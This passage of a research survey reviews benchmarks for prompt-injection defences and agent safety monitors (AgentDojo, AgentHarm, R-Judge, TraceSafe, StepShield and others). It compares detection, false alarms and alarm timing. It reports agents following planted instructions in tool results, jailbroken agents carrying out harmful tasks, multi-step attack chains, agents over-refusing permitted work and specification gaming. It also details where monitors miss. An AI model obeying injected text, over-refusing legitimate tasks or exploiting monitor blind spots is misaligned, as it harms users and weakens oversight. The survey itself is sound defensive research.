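AgentDojo's own detector is a small classifier from the company ProtectAI. It checks each tool result for planted instructions and stops the agent if it finds any. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded in 2024 that it raised too many false alarms.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues later reran this early classifier with GPT-4o on the original tasks. With no attack present, the share of tasks completed fell from 83% to 41%. The largest drop was in Slack, from 92% to 24%. These results are weak evidence about current classifiers. A single alarm ends the run, and AgentDojo tasks take about 3.5 steps on average. If the detector's errors were independent and each step returned one result, false alarms on about 19% of harmless results would halve the number of completed tasks.

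The Sanitizer removes suspicious text and lets the run continue, which reduces utility less. Benign utility with the Sanitizer was 68% in the same set of runs and 74% in the paper's main comparison. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined the nine tasks in which utility dropped repeatedly. They attributed the drop to the Sanitizer removing needed content in two tasks and to the agent's mistakes in the other seven.

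### AgentDyn and over-blocking

A defence can do well on AgentDojo by holding the agent to a plan made at the start, because only 6 of the 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. It can also treat any instruction in outside data as hostile with little penalty, since AgentDojo contains few helpful ones. Li and colleagues built AgentDyn to remove both shortcuts.

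AgentDyn has 60 user tasks and 28 attacker goals in three suites (shopping, GitHub and daily life), which combine into 560 security cases. To finish every task, the agent must replan and read at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page telling it to log in first. Tasks take 7.1 steps on average, with 33 tools available, compared with 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo. Scoring follows the AgentDojo pattern.

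The results for GPT-4o cover classifiers that screen tool results and systems that restrict what the agent may do.

| Defence | How it works | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| ProtectAI | Classifier on tool results | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | Classifier on tool results | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | Classifier on tool results | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
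| Tool filter | Tools chosen in advance | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | Fixed program written from the user's request | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | Tool permissions, updated during the run | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Initial plan, with a check on departures from it | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

Most of the low attack success rates in the table belong to agents that complete almost no tasks. With CaMeL, no attack succeeds, but the agent completes no user tasks either. On AgentDojo, according to figures that Bhagwatkar and colleagues cite, it also allowed no successful attacks but completed 54% of tasks when not under attack. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to CaMeL's design, which turns the user's request into code before the agent has seen any outside data and then enforces that order of steps. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks and also runs them on AgentDyn, leaves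 CaMeL out of its AgentDyn tests because it would need extensive policies for each suite.

ProtectAI's classifier is the detector that comes with AgentDojo. The longer runs alone don't seem to explain its benign utility of zero, because at the 19% rate estimated above, the agent should still have completed about 12% of the tasks over 7.1 steps. Li and colleagues attribute the zero to the helpful instructions, which the classifier can't tell from malicious ones.

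PromptGuard2 does no visible damage when there is no attack (the gain over the undefended agent is only four tasks out of 60). Under attack, utility falls from 56% to 21%, because the system discards the whole tool result whenever the classifier detects an injection, including any information the agent needed. Even a correct detection can therefore ruin the task. This loss would not show up in benign utility or in the false-positive rate on harmless runs.

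Li and colleagues found that Progent assigned permissions less accurately with larger tool sets, and that its errors accumulated until it blocked nearly every useful tool late in a run. DRIFT keeps more utility because a validator can approve steps outside the initial plan.

AgentDyn tests learned classifiers and systems with explicit restrictions on the same cases, but it scores them only by what happens to the agent, so its results can't be used to compare detection at equal false-positive rates. Agents often stopped to ask for confirmation, so Li and colleagues instructed them to complete every task without asking. As a result, the benchmark can't test an enforcer that refers doubtful payments to the user. Li and colleagues describe the benchmark as small and still far from real conditions, and their main tests use a single standard attack.

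### AgentHarm and the missing monitor

In AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the user is honest and the harm comes from outside. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) covers harmful requests from the user. It tests whether agents refuse these requests and whether a jailbroken agent can still carry them out well.

AgentHarm has 110 basic tasks, ten in each of eleven categories: fraud, cybercrime, self-harm, harassment, sexual content, copyright, drugs, disinformation, hate, violence and terrorism. Each task comes in a detailed and an open-ended form, both with and without a hint about which tool to use first, which makes 440 tasks in all. The tools are harmless imitations that return prepared answers. Andriushchenko and colleagues hold back 30% of the tasks so that developers can't train on them.

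Every harmful task has a harmless counterpart on the same subject. In one pair, the harmful task is to order a forged passport, and the harmless one is to report a lost passport to a consulate.

Grading uses a checklist, and the agent gets partial credit for passing some of the checks. For the forged passport, fixed code checks whether the agent called the expected tools, called them in the right order and wrote to the right address. A language model checks only whether the email asks for the passport. A separate language-model judge reads all of the agent's messages for a refusal, since some agents refuse only after using several tools.

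In the 2024 results, Mistral Large 2 refused 1% of the harmful requests and had a harm score of 82%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85% and scored 14%. Adding a standard text meant to overcome refusals raised Claude's harm score to 69%. With that text, Claude scored 82% on the tasks it did not refuse, the same as on the harmless counterparts, so the attack had not made it less capable. The harmless tasks thus help to rule out that an agent failed to do harm simply because it was too weak, a possibility that AgentDojo leaves open.

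AgentHarm doesn't include a monitor, so testers have to add their own. At Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate, the 264 tasks in the public test set would produce only about 40 harmful runs for the monitor to detect, so a tester needs an agent that complies. *StepGuard* uses AgentHarm to test whether its guard suppresses harmful tasks, with the harm score as the main measure. That score falls both when the guard blocks a call and when the agent refuses, so the tester has to record blocks and refusals separately to know which lowered the score.

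Testers could get a false-positive rate by also running the monitor on the harmless counterparts, which AgentHarm uses to measure competence. They must also decide which runs count as harmful, because the harm score is a matter of degree. An agent that makes three harmful calls before refusing could be counted either way. Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that the grading sometimes misses a valid way of doing the task, which could make a correct alarm count as a false one in a monitor test. Some of the collections in the next section start from AgentHarm runs and add harm labels.

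The requests in AgentHarm are openly malicious, so a monitor that sees the user's message can raise an alarm before the agent has done anything. This is useful in practice, but it tests how well the monitor judges requests. To test whether the monitor can recognise harmful actions, a tester would have to withhold the request and show the monitor only the tool calls and their results.

### GuardianAgentBench and recovered failures

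*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) covers agents that fail for ordinary reasons as well as agents under attack. It has 580 scenarios in six domains, includes five kinds of attack, and runs agents in three frameworks that companies use to build them (LangChain, LlamaIndex and Vectara). It tests six models, and the best combination of model and framework reached an overall accuracy of 74.8.

Its guardrail recovered 19.9% of failures at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. A failure counts as recovered only if the agent gets the scenario right after the guardrail intervenes, so the 19.9% excludes failures that the guardrail only detected and stopped. The benchmark therefore suits enforcers better than monitors that only report.

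The two percentages also apply to different groups of runs. If the accuracy figure is the share of scenarios passed, and the false-positive rate is the share of passed scenarios that the guardrail causes to fail, the best system would have about 434 successes and 146 failures. The guardrail would turn about 29 of the failures into successes and about two of the successes into failures, raising accuracy to roughly 79%. This modest improvement would leave about four in five failures in place.

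Blocking alone could not fix many of those. *GuardianAgentBench* finds that stronger models mostly fail by not calling tools the task requires, while weaker ones choose the wrong tools or call too many. An enforcer can't block a call that the agent never makes, as when the shop's agent skips step 5, so it would have to prompt the agent to act before the run ends.

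## Collections of labelled trajectories

In a fixed collection of labelled trajectories, each run or step has a label, usually "safe" or "unsafe". The tester feeds the runs to a monitor and compares its verdicts with the labels. How much the resulting score means depends on where the runs came from and who labelled them. AgentDojo and AgentHarm instead produce new runs for every test, so the tester has to decide afterwards which of them a monitor should have flagged.

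### Where the runs come from

The easiest source of trajectories is runs that other projects have published. *R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) contains 569 records, 300 of them unsafe. Most (414) come from InjecAgent, a benchmark of indirect prompt injections. The others concern accidents. In one, the user asks the agent to turn off the electrical devices in an empty house, and it turns off the security cameras too. Yuan and colleagues took many of the accident records from two other projects and constructed 55 by hand, some by replacing the risky action in an unsafe run with a safe one. The records are short, averaging 2.6 turns and 206 words. *AgentAuditor* (2025) praises the labels but criticises the collection's size and its failure to separate accidents clearly from attacks.

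Researchers can also collect trajectories by attacking an agent. *ShieldAgent* (2025) started from 960 web instructions and attacked a web agent to make it break written policies, producing 3,110 unsafe runs. Human annotators then reviewed each run's label and the list of policies it broke. These lists are useful for testing formal monitors, which must identify the rule a run violates.

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) contains 483 automatically generated attacks. Each is a chain of two to six tool calls in which every call but the last looks harmless by itself. One chain destroys the only copy of an important document. The generation software runs every call in a simulated environment before accepting a chain, to check that the harmful sequence is possible. Some of the environments come from SHADE-Arena, a suite for detecting sabotage. A language model writes the early part of each conversation,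 and the agent under test takes over only for the final goal.

A fourth approach is to start with good runs and damage them. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceSafe*, built TraceSafe-Bench this way:

1. Five language models attempt multi-step tasks from a public test of tool use, and the researchers keep only runs with perfect execution.
2. For each step and each of 12 fault types, a check decides whether the fault could plausibly occur there.
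3. Fixed code makes the edit, such as renaming a tool or adding an argument. A language model may supply a value or some wording, but it does not rewrite the run.
4. The trace stops at the altered step.

In the shop's honest run, this method would change the account in step 4 from 2207 to 9914 and delete step 5. Nobody would need to search the trace for the fault, because its position is already known.

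TraceSafe-Bench has over 1,000 traces. The faults include planted instructions and leaked credentials, but also invented tool names, superfluous arguments and outdated tool versions. Another fault is a tool definition that no longer specifies whether an argument should be text or a number. A monitor built to stop misdirected payments could reasonably ignore this fault, but it would get a lower score for doing so.

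The remaining three collections differ mainly in what the monitor has to judge. The *AgentDoG* paper introduced ATBench, which contains complete generated runs. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) adds versions for the agents OpenClaw and Codex, and one version of ATBench has 500 runs, 296 of them unsafe. TS-Bench, from *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026), consists of single decisions. A monitor sees the available tools, the history so far and one proposed tool call, and has to judge whether running the call would be unsafe. Some items come from AgentDojo and AgentHarm. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has 3,010 samples from question answering, coding and reasoning, so it is less informative about tool calls than the others.

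### Who decides what is unsafe

Six of the R-Judge authors labelled and cross-checked its records. Their rules count a risky action as unsafe, even if the user requested it, unless the agent first asks for confirmation. Yuan and colleagues report that GPT-4o sometimes noticed that the agent should have asked but still called the run safe. That verdict is wrong under their rules, but it could be right under the policy of a shop owner who doesn't want to confirm every payment.

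Yuan and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between human and GPT-4 scores on 50 unsafe records. This figure measures how reliably GPT-4 grades a model's explanation of the risk. How often two people would give a run the same label matters more for a monitor's score, but the figure does not measure that. If 2% of the runs labelled harmless are harmful, a perfect monitor will appear to have a false-positive rate of 2%. Labels with that much error cannot show whether a monitor achieves the very low false-positive rate required where harm is rare.

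AgentDoG used several models to label the first ATBench. For specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the letter of a task while defeating its purpose, AutoMonitor-Bench keeps a case only if two experts independently agree. This makes the labels more reliable but removes disputed cases, where monitors probably make more errors.

TS-Bench labels tool calls at three levels, with the middle level for doubtful calls. *ToolSafe* counts doubtful calls as safe in its "loose" scoring, while its "exact" scoring requires the monitor to choose the correct level. *StepGuard* drops the doubtful calls from the part of TS-Bench derived from AgentHarm. A monitor can therefore have several TS-Bench scores, depending on how doubtful calls are handled.

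Labels also differ in how much of the run they cover. *ATBench* (2026) gives each run one verdict and, if the run is unsafe, one label each for the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the resulting harm. It has no step labels. If the shop's run were in ATBench, a monitor that flagged the harmless mailbox search at step 1 would get the same credit as one that flagged the payment. TraceSafe-Bench and TS-Bench would count the early alarm as an error if they tested that step. Step labels can also be used to measure how promptly a monitor raises an alarm, which is the purpose of another benchmark, StepShield.

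| Collection | Size | Source of runs | Source of labels | Unit judged | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 569 records, 53% unsafe | Earlier projects, some handmade | Six author-annotators | Run | GPT-4o: 15% missed, 48% false positives |
| ShieldAgent-Bench | 3,110 unsafe runs, plus safe ones | Attacks on a web agent | Human review | Run | Accuracy and false-positive rate |
| STAC | 483 attacks | Generated, then executed | Construction and a judge model | Final goal | 91.2% average attack success |
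| TraceSafe-Bench | Over 1,000 traces | Correct runs with inserted faults | Construction | Step | Qwen3-14B: 17% missed, 16% false positives, when naming the risk |
| ATBench | 500 runs in one version | Generated | Several models, in the first version | Run | Qwen3Guard-4B: macro-F1 of 36% |
| TS-Bench | – | AgentDojo, AgentHarm and others | Three safety levels | Tool call | TS-Guard best of four in exact scoring |
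| AutoMonitor-Bench | 3,010 samples, half misbehaviour | Existing datasets and prompted models | Human preferences, construction and experts | Response | GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast among the best balanced |

### What a recording leaves out

Replay gives every monitor the same runs, so Yang, Hu and colleagues could compare 22 models on the same 3,010 samples. Its drawback is that the agent can't react, which matters more for some collections than for others. TraceSafe-Bench and TS-Bench stop at the action in question, so the monitor has roughly the information an enforcer would have before the tool runs. ATBench provides the whole finished run, so a monitor can use the bank's confirmation or the user's later complaint to decide that a payment was wrong. The monitor's score may overstate how well it would have done while blocking was still possible.

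A recording fixes the attacker's actions as well as the agent's. In the live version of STAC, the attacker has up to three turns to reach the final goal and changes its approach after each response, but a saved run contains only one of the possible sequences.

### Misses and false alarms side by side

R-Judge's main score is F1, which conceals large differences. The first three rows below come from Yuan and colleagues, and the last is calculated from the number of safe and unsafe records.

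| Monitor | Unsafe records missed | Safe records flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 48% | 0.745 |
| GPT-4o with two worked examples | 23% | 33% | 0.742 |
| Llama Guard 2 8B | 26% | 36% | 0.718 |
| A monitor that flags everything | 0% | 100% | 0.690 |

The worked examples hardly change GPT-4o's F1, but they remove almost a third of its false alarms and add more misses. Yuan and colleagues conclude that only GPT-4o clearly beats random guessing, which has an F1 of 0.513. Flagging every trajectory is a harder baseline, and it beats ten of the eleven models in their main comparison.

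GPT-4o's error rates also differed between the two kinds of record. On records where an attacker might have planted an instruction, it missed 8.5% of the unsafe ones and flagged 58% of the safe ones. On the accident records, it missed 28% of the unsafe ones and flagged 11% of the safe ones. It may have flagged records for containing a planted instruction, even when the agent had not obeyed it. These results are from 2024, so they are more useful for understanding the benchmark than for judging current monitors.

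TraceSafe-Bench has newer models, though mostly small or inexpensive ones. For the table below, the miss rate is 100% minus the average accuracy across the 12 fault types. (The averages for unsafe traces printed in the paper appear, for many systems, to include the harmless traces by mistake.)

| System | Question | Harmful traces missed | Harmless traces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Safe or unsafe? | 8% | 83% |
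| GCP, a commercial guardrail | Safe or unsafe? | 9% | 80% |
| Qwen3-14B | Safe or unsafe? | 12% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Safe or unsafe? | 27% | 61% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Safe or unsafe? | 47% | 35% |
| Guardrail based on Llama 3 8B | Safe or unsafe? | 86% | 2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Which broad kind of risk, if any? | 17% | 16% |

When prompted for a simple verdict, Qwen3-14B flagged 88% of the harmful traces and 86% of the harmless ones, so its alarms did almost nothing to distinguish them. When the prompt required a broad category of risk instead, its false-positive rate fell by 70 percentage points and it still classified 83% of the harmful traces correctly. The wording of the question made more difference than the choice among most of these models. A tester who compares a formal monitor with a model given one badly phrased prompt would learn little about learned monitors in general.

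Chen and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models consistently outperform specialised guardrails. The yes-or-no results don't support this if false alarms count as much as missed detections. Most of the general-purpose models flag nearly everything, most of the specialised ones flag very little, and both groups have an average accuracy not far from 50%. Judging from the percentages, there are about 90 harmless traces, so a measured false-positive rate of 35% could easily be ten points too high or too low.

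AutoMonitor-Bench reports a miss rate and a false-alarm rate for every model. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and models that missed less generally raised more false alarms (correlation −0.54). Yang, Hu and colleagues also asked monitors to quote evidence for each violation they flagged. This reduced misses for explicit safety violations but sharply increased false alarms, possibly because suspicious-looking text is easy to quote out of context.

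The other collections give less to compare. STAC reports how often attacks succeed against agents, which averages 91.2% after several turns. Researchers have replayed both STAC and R-Judge through formal monitors. STAC's 483 cases are all attacks, so replaying them gives a detection rate, but measuring false positives requires harmless runs from another source. Removing the last call from each attack would not fully solve this, because an alarm during the preparation for an attack isn't clearly false.

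*Agent Safety From Within* reports that Qwen3Guard-4B, a guard for harmful text, had a macro-F1 of 36.3% on ATBench. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe runs. On a set split evenly between the two, a guard that gives the same answer every time scores 33.3%. Like TS-Guard's exact score on TS-Bench, macro-F1 doesn't separate misses from false alarms.

### Reading structured data

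A guardrail for tool calls has to read nested lists of names, types and values, often in JSON. Chen and colleagues found that models' performance on TraceSafe-Bench correlated strongly with their scores on benchmarks for turning structured data into text (ρ = 0.79), but hardly at all with their resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training.

The result makes sense for the shop. Noticing that 9914 differs from the account in an earlier lookup requires reading two records carefully, and a model that is good at refusing dangerous requests may not be good at that. The result is also a reason not to choose a tool-call monitor by its score on chat safety tests.

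Still, the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the calculation included all 20 systems that Chen and colleagues tested, a 95% interval would run from about 0.53 to 0.91, and a measured correlation of zero could reflect a true one as high as 0.44. Seven of the 12 fault types concern invented tools, wrong arguments or faulty definitions, so attention to structure helps on this benchmark. The correlation might be lower on a collection of misdirected payments and leaked secrets. It also doesn't show that training a guardrail on structured data would improve the guardrail, since stronger models tend to be better at many things.

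### Pairs that differ in one respect

The harmful and harmless runs in a collection often involve different tasks, which makes it hard to know whether a monitor responded to the harm or to the task. In a paired design, each harmful run is matched with a harmless run of the same task, as in the two versions of the shop's run.

Pairs allow a stricter score. A monitor solves a pair only if it flags the harmful member and leaves the other alone. If its detection rate is D and its false-positive rate is F, then

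D − F ≤ share of pairs solved ≤ the smaller of D and 1 − F

A monitor with 80% detection and 30% false positives could thus solve anywhere from 50% to 70% of the pairs.

AutoMonitor-Bench has 1,505 pairs, some more closely matched than others. For sycophancy, Yang, Hu and colleagues gave a model the same problem with and without a misleading cue. They kept the case only if the model answered correctly without the cue and switched to the suggested wrong answer with it. For harmful requests, they used pairs of answers from a dataset in which people had marked which answer they preferred. Those answers may differ in length, tone and content, and the preferred one may only be the less bad of the two.

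*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) varies whether a task looks risky separately from whether the agent has permission to do it. Each task family has four versions with the same tools and a similar workflow.

| | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Looks routine | Easy-benign | Covert-malicious |
| Looks risky | Hard-benign | Harmful-source |

The process starts with an openly harmful task. A language model disguises it as routine work, writes a plainly lawful task on the same topic, and then combines the two into a hard-benign task, which looks suspicious but is allowed. In the shop, this might be an urgent, owner-approved payment to a new account. A monitor that reacts to urgency and new accounts would flag the payment, while one that checks for approval would let it through.

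*AgentBoundary* tests agents, so its results are not detection rates. GPT-5.5 was safe in 99.5% of the covert-malicious tasks but completed only 28.7% of the hard-benign ones. Kimi K3 was equally safe and completed 58.7%, so an agent can be this safe without completing so few benign tasks. A version of Qwen3.8-27B without the usual refusals completed 90.2% of the hard-benign tasks but was safe in only 66.4% of the covert-malicious ones. Agents can also fail at permitted work for reasons other than caution. SmolLM3-3B completed only 4.6% of the hard-benign tasks, but its safety score was 78.7%, so it was probably too weak to do them.

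Human reviewers found the intended contrast between hard-benign and covert-malicious tasks in 98.0% of the families they checked. Human and automatic helpfulness scores, on a scale from 0 to 3, were within one point in 91.0% of cases. This agreement is less impressive because 2 is a pass and 1 is a fail, so two graders can be within one point and still disagree about the outcome.

A monitor test built on these families would have the same problem as one built on AgentHarm, because when an agent refuses, the run contains no violation to detect. With GPT-5.5, almost none of the covert-malicious runs would contain one.

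### Clues in model-written runs

Model-written runs may be too easy to classify. If different processes write the harmful and harmless runs, the two sets may differ in wording, length or topic. A trained monitor could learn those differences and score well without detecting the violation itself. A formal monitor that reads only tool names and arguments can't use differences in prose style, so comparing both monitors on the same runs could favour the trained one.

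R-Judge contains a clue of this kind even though people labelled its records. Only 31% of its finance records are unsafe, compared with 62% of those about everyday software. A rule that calls every record unsafe unless it concerns finance uses no information about what the agent did, yet it would catch 87% of the unsafe records while flagging 68% of the safe ones. Its F1 would be 0.70, only slightly better than flagging everything. The clue is therefore weak, but a trained monitor can combine many weak clues.

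TraceSafe-Bench avoids some of the problem because its harmful traces are edited versions of ordinary runs, but the edits may still make them recognisable. Chen and colleagues cut the harmful traces off at the fault and describe the harmless ones as unaltered. If the harmless traces run to the end, a monitor could learn to treat any unfinished run as harmful. The prompted models in their tests evidently didn't do this, since they flagged many harmless traces, but a model trained on the collection might.

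The fine-tuning experiments on AutoMonitor-Bench show that a monitor trained on one kind of misbehaviour can fail on another. Yang, Hu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of insecure code. On new examples of the same kind, its miss rate fell from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms, but it missed 86% of specification gaming in code. After training on all the categories together, the model still missed 70% of specification gaming, up from 49% before any training.

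These results fit the objection but don't prove it. The model may have learned a real skill, such as spotting insecure code, that is useless for detecting other misbehaviour. In a similarly ambiguous example from *TRACE* (2026), an agent raises the speed of an assembly line from 5 to 8 at the user's request. The run is labelled "unsafe", but the learned monitor accepts it. *TRACE* attributes such misses to the lack of obvious signs of attack, such as an injected instruction. The monitor may rely too much on those signs, or it may lack information about what speed is dangerous for the machine.

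Training on several collections and testing on another is a better check. *Agent Safety From Within* does this with six sets, including R-Judge, TraceSafe and ATBench, holding out one at a time for testing. A clue found in only one set then doesn't help at test time, though clues shared by all the sets still can. The score may also drop because the sets define "unsafe" differently.

To isolate the effect of style, a tester could train a monitor on the runs with every tool name, argument and result removed. If the monitor still separated harmful from harmless runs, the remaining prose must contain clues, though some might be legitimate, such as an agent stating a harmful plan. A tester could also have one model rewrite the prose in both runs of each pair, leaving the tool calls unchanged. None of the experiments above includes either test, so the size of the effect is unknown. The risk is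 greatest for monitors trained on the same collection used to test them. A prompted language model hasn't been trained on that collection unless the public benchmark was in its training data.

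## Whether the alarm comes in time

An enforcer can use a verdict only while the harmful action is still pending. Collections with one label per run don't test whether the verdict comes in time, because an alarm gets full credit whichever step it is raised at.

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that scores timing. It has 9,429 recorded runs of coding agents, and each harmful run is labelled with the step where the agent departs from its authorised task.

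### How StepShield measures timing

Felicia and colleagues based the runs on 127 incident patterns, which they took from agents they had monitored at work, databases of attack techniques and software flaws, and public reports of AI failures. The patterns fall into six categories, including leaked data, destroyed data and hidden access for later use. GPT-4o and Claude 3 then wrote the runs, which are 3 to 20 steps long. For a harmful run, the prompt specified the violation and the step at which the agent should depart from its task. Human reviewers and another model checked the labels.

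The benchmark has three measures of timing:

- The early intervention rate is the share of detected harmful runs in which the first alarm comes at the departure or within three steps after it.
- The intervention gap is the average number of steps from the departure to the first alarm. An alarm before the departure counts as a negative number.
- Tokens saved is the share of the agent's text after the departure that stopping the run at the alarm would have avoided. It leaves out runs in which the alarm came before the departure.

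Suppose a coding agent takes 12 steps of equal length and departs from its task at step 6 by copying customer data to an outside server. A monitor could raise its first alarm too early, promptly or late.

| First alarm | Counts as early intervention? | Gap | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | No, premature | −3 | Left out |
| Step 7 | Yes | +1 | 6/7 = 86% |
| Step 11 | No, late | +5 | 2/7 = 29% |

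If one monitor produced these alarms in three such runs, its early intervention rate would be 33%, its average intervention gap +1 step, and its tokens saved 57%. The average gap is small only because the premature alarm offsets much of the late one's delay.

All three measures leave out undetected runs, so none would change if the monitor missed a fourth run completely. Multiplying the early intervention rate by the detection rate gives the share of all harmful runs caught in time. With three of four runs detected, that share would be 33% × 75% = 25%.

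### A language-model judge against 847 rules

The main results come from 108 harmful and 108 harmless runs, based on incident templates that Felicia and colleagues had not used to develop the monitors. They tested a language-model judge with several underlying models, and StaticGuard, which matches the agent's actions against 847 patterns.

| Monitor | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Early intervention rate | Harmful runs caught in time |
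|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, GPT-4.1-mini | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | 85% |
| Judge, o4-mini | 88% | 0.9% | 0.97 | 85% |
| Judge, Claude Opus 4 | 93% | 5.6% | 0.93 | 86% |
| StaticGuard | 86% | 78% | 0.23 | 20% |

StaticGuard's detection rate was almost as high as that of the judge based on o4-mini, but more than three quarters of StaticGuard's alarms came before the agent had done anything wrong. Its early intervention rate was no better than the 0.24 that Felicia and colleagues give for random timing.

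The three judges caught nearly the same number of harmful runs in time, 92 or 93 of the 108. GPT-4.1-mini detected eight more runs than o4-mini but caught no more in time. It also flagged six harmless runs, while o4-mini flagged one.

These results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that no existing method combines high detection, few false alarms and timely intervention. The GPT-4.1-mini judge seems to achieve all three. Its 5.6% false-positive rate may be too high where harm is rare, but this is much less of a concern for o4-mini, whose rate is 0.9%.

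The claim fits a different set of results better. On 1,278 runs in matched harmful and harmless pairs, the GPT-4.1-mini judge detected only 62% of the harmful runs and flagged 36.4% of the harmless ones. Its early intervention rate was 0.59, so it caught about 37% of the harmful runs in time.

### How far the StepShield results carry

StaticGuard had a higher false-positive rate than the judge on the held-out set, where it flagged 78% of the harmless runs, but a lower one on the paired set, where it flagged 18.6%. Felicia and colleagues explain that the paired runs share templates with the ones they used to develop the patterns. This would make the harmless runs easy for StaticGuard, but it doesn't explain why they were so much harder for the judge. The judge's false-positive rate is therefore uncertain, although its timing was better than StaticGuard's on both sets.

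The difference in timing is probably not due to chance. Even with only 108 harmful runs, the 95% intervals for the share caught in time are about 77% to 91% for the GPT-4.1-mini judge and 13% to 28% for StaticGuard. These intervals assume the runs are independent, so they are too narrow if several runs share a template.

Clues in the model-written prose are a bigger concern, because the violation was already planned when the model began writing a harmful run. The opening steps of a harmful run also differ in wording from those of its harmless partner, as the appendix acknowledges, although the main text describes the violation as the only difference. The main text also states that reviewers checked every run, but according to the appendix they checked only the runs where the checking model's verdict differed from the label, plus a fifth of the others.

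The evidence from Felicia and colleagues is too narrow to support their conclusion that all pattern-based monitors in use are unsuited to real-time oversight. It comes from two rule-based systems, StaticGuard and ConstraintGuard, the second of which had an early intervention rate of 0.08. StaticGuard's poor timing may result from its many false alarms. In runs of about 13 steps, a monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless step in nine would flag about 78% of harmless runs and would often raise an alarm before the departure. A narrower set of rules might not have this problem.

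The keyword filter in *SafetyDrift*, by contrast, often raised an alarm too late, because it could do so only when the agent invoked a dangerous tool. So a rule-based monitor can be too early or too late, depending on its rules. StepShield's main comparison doesn't include a formal monitor that tracks the history of the run. The evidence on how early formal obligations fire comes from recorded AgentDojo attacks, which a later section covers.

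Learned monitors aren't always timely or accurate either. In SafetyDrift's tests, a language-model judge detected 53% of violating runs but also flagged 38% of safe ones. Including the previous three steps in its input raised detection to 58% and false positives to 47%. On StepShield's paired set, the judge's early intervention rate was highest, at 0.59, when it was given the previous five steps, and fell to 0.55 when it was given the whole history.

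The judges in *StepShield* (Felicia, Eniolade and colleagues, 2026) are also old, since the paper was first submitted in January 2026 and uses models from 2025.

### Where the window should open and close

StepShield's window always extends three steps past the departure, even if the harm happens at once, which is a serious weakness for testing enforcers. On the paired set, the judge's early intervention rate falls from 0.59 to 0.34 if the window extends only one step past the departure. Alarms within that shorter window cover about 21% of all harmful runs, and some of them still came one step too late to block the departure itself.

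Two papers from October 2026 define the end of the window by the harm. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) marks three steps in each unsafe run: the first at which the risk is visible, the one that breaks the policy, and the last at which stopping the agent still prevents the harm. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), the window starts when the agent first commits to anything harmful and ends when it carries out the harmful goal.

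The scoring rules give different results for the shop's attacked run, in which the agent reads the planted instruction at step 2 and pays the wrong account at step 4.

| First alarm | StepShield | StepSafe | Pramod and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, search the mailbox | Premature | Harm prevented, but early | Early |
| Step 3, look up past payments | Premature | Timely | Early |
| Step 4, pay account 9914 | Timely | Timely | Timely |
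| Step 5, email the supplier | Timely | Missed | Late |

StepShield credits an alarm at step 5, when the money has gone, but not one at step 3, when the planted instruction is already visible. For an enforcer, step 3 is the better time to ask the owner about the account. StepSafe's rule suits this case better, but its main safety figure also credits an alarm at step 1, before there is any evidence of an attack. Readers therefore need to consider that figure together with the share of safe runs that the monitor leaves alone.

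Gu and colleagues report both figures across five collections, including R-Judge, AgentHarm and ATBench.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs never flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 88.5% |
| StepSafe-8B | 21.7% | 74.8% |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 78.5% |
| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 41.3% |

Among these monitors, AgentDoG stops the most unsafe runs in time, but it also flags most of the safe ones. StepSafe-8B, which Gu and colleagues trained to time its interventions, does about as well as Claude Sonnet 5 at preventing harm but flags more than twice as many safe runs. On 1,260 unsafe runs with at least one action before the last preventable step, StepSafe-8B first intervened exactly at that step in 29.3%, intervened earlier in about 60%, and missed 10.9%.

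All these results depend on which step the annotation marks as the last preventable one. Gu and colleagues support their annotation by showing that a score based on timely stops correlates at 0.98 with a score that ignores timing. This is weak support because the two scores would agree perfectly if the annotation marked the end of every run as the last preventable step.

Pramod and colleagues use about 6,200 transcripts to test 17 monitor configurations on two kinds of misuse: a user splitting a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent, and an agent reading a planted instruction. Monitors that judged the agent's actions ranked harmful runs above harmless ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.95 for split requests and 0.99 for planted instructions. But every monitor was poor at locating the harm in runs with split requests.

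Monitors that judged the content of the conversation had an AUROC of only 0.52 for planted instructions, probably because the harmless runs also contain these instructions and differ only in that the agent refuses to follow them.

The window Pramod and colleagues use can still be too generous. In one of their runs, at message 25, the agent commits to sending a deceptive email. It receives passwords in reply and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 60 would get full credit, even though the agent had already stolen the passwords. A run with several harms may need a separate deadline for each.

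### When the facts change after the check

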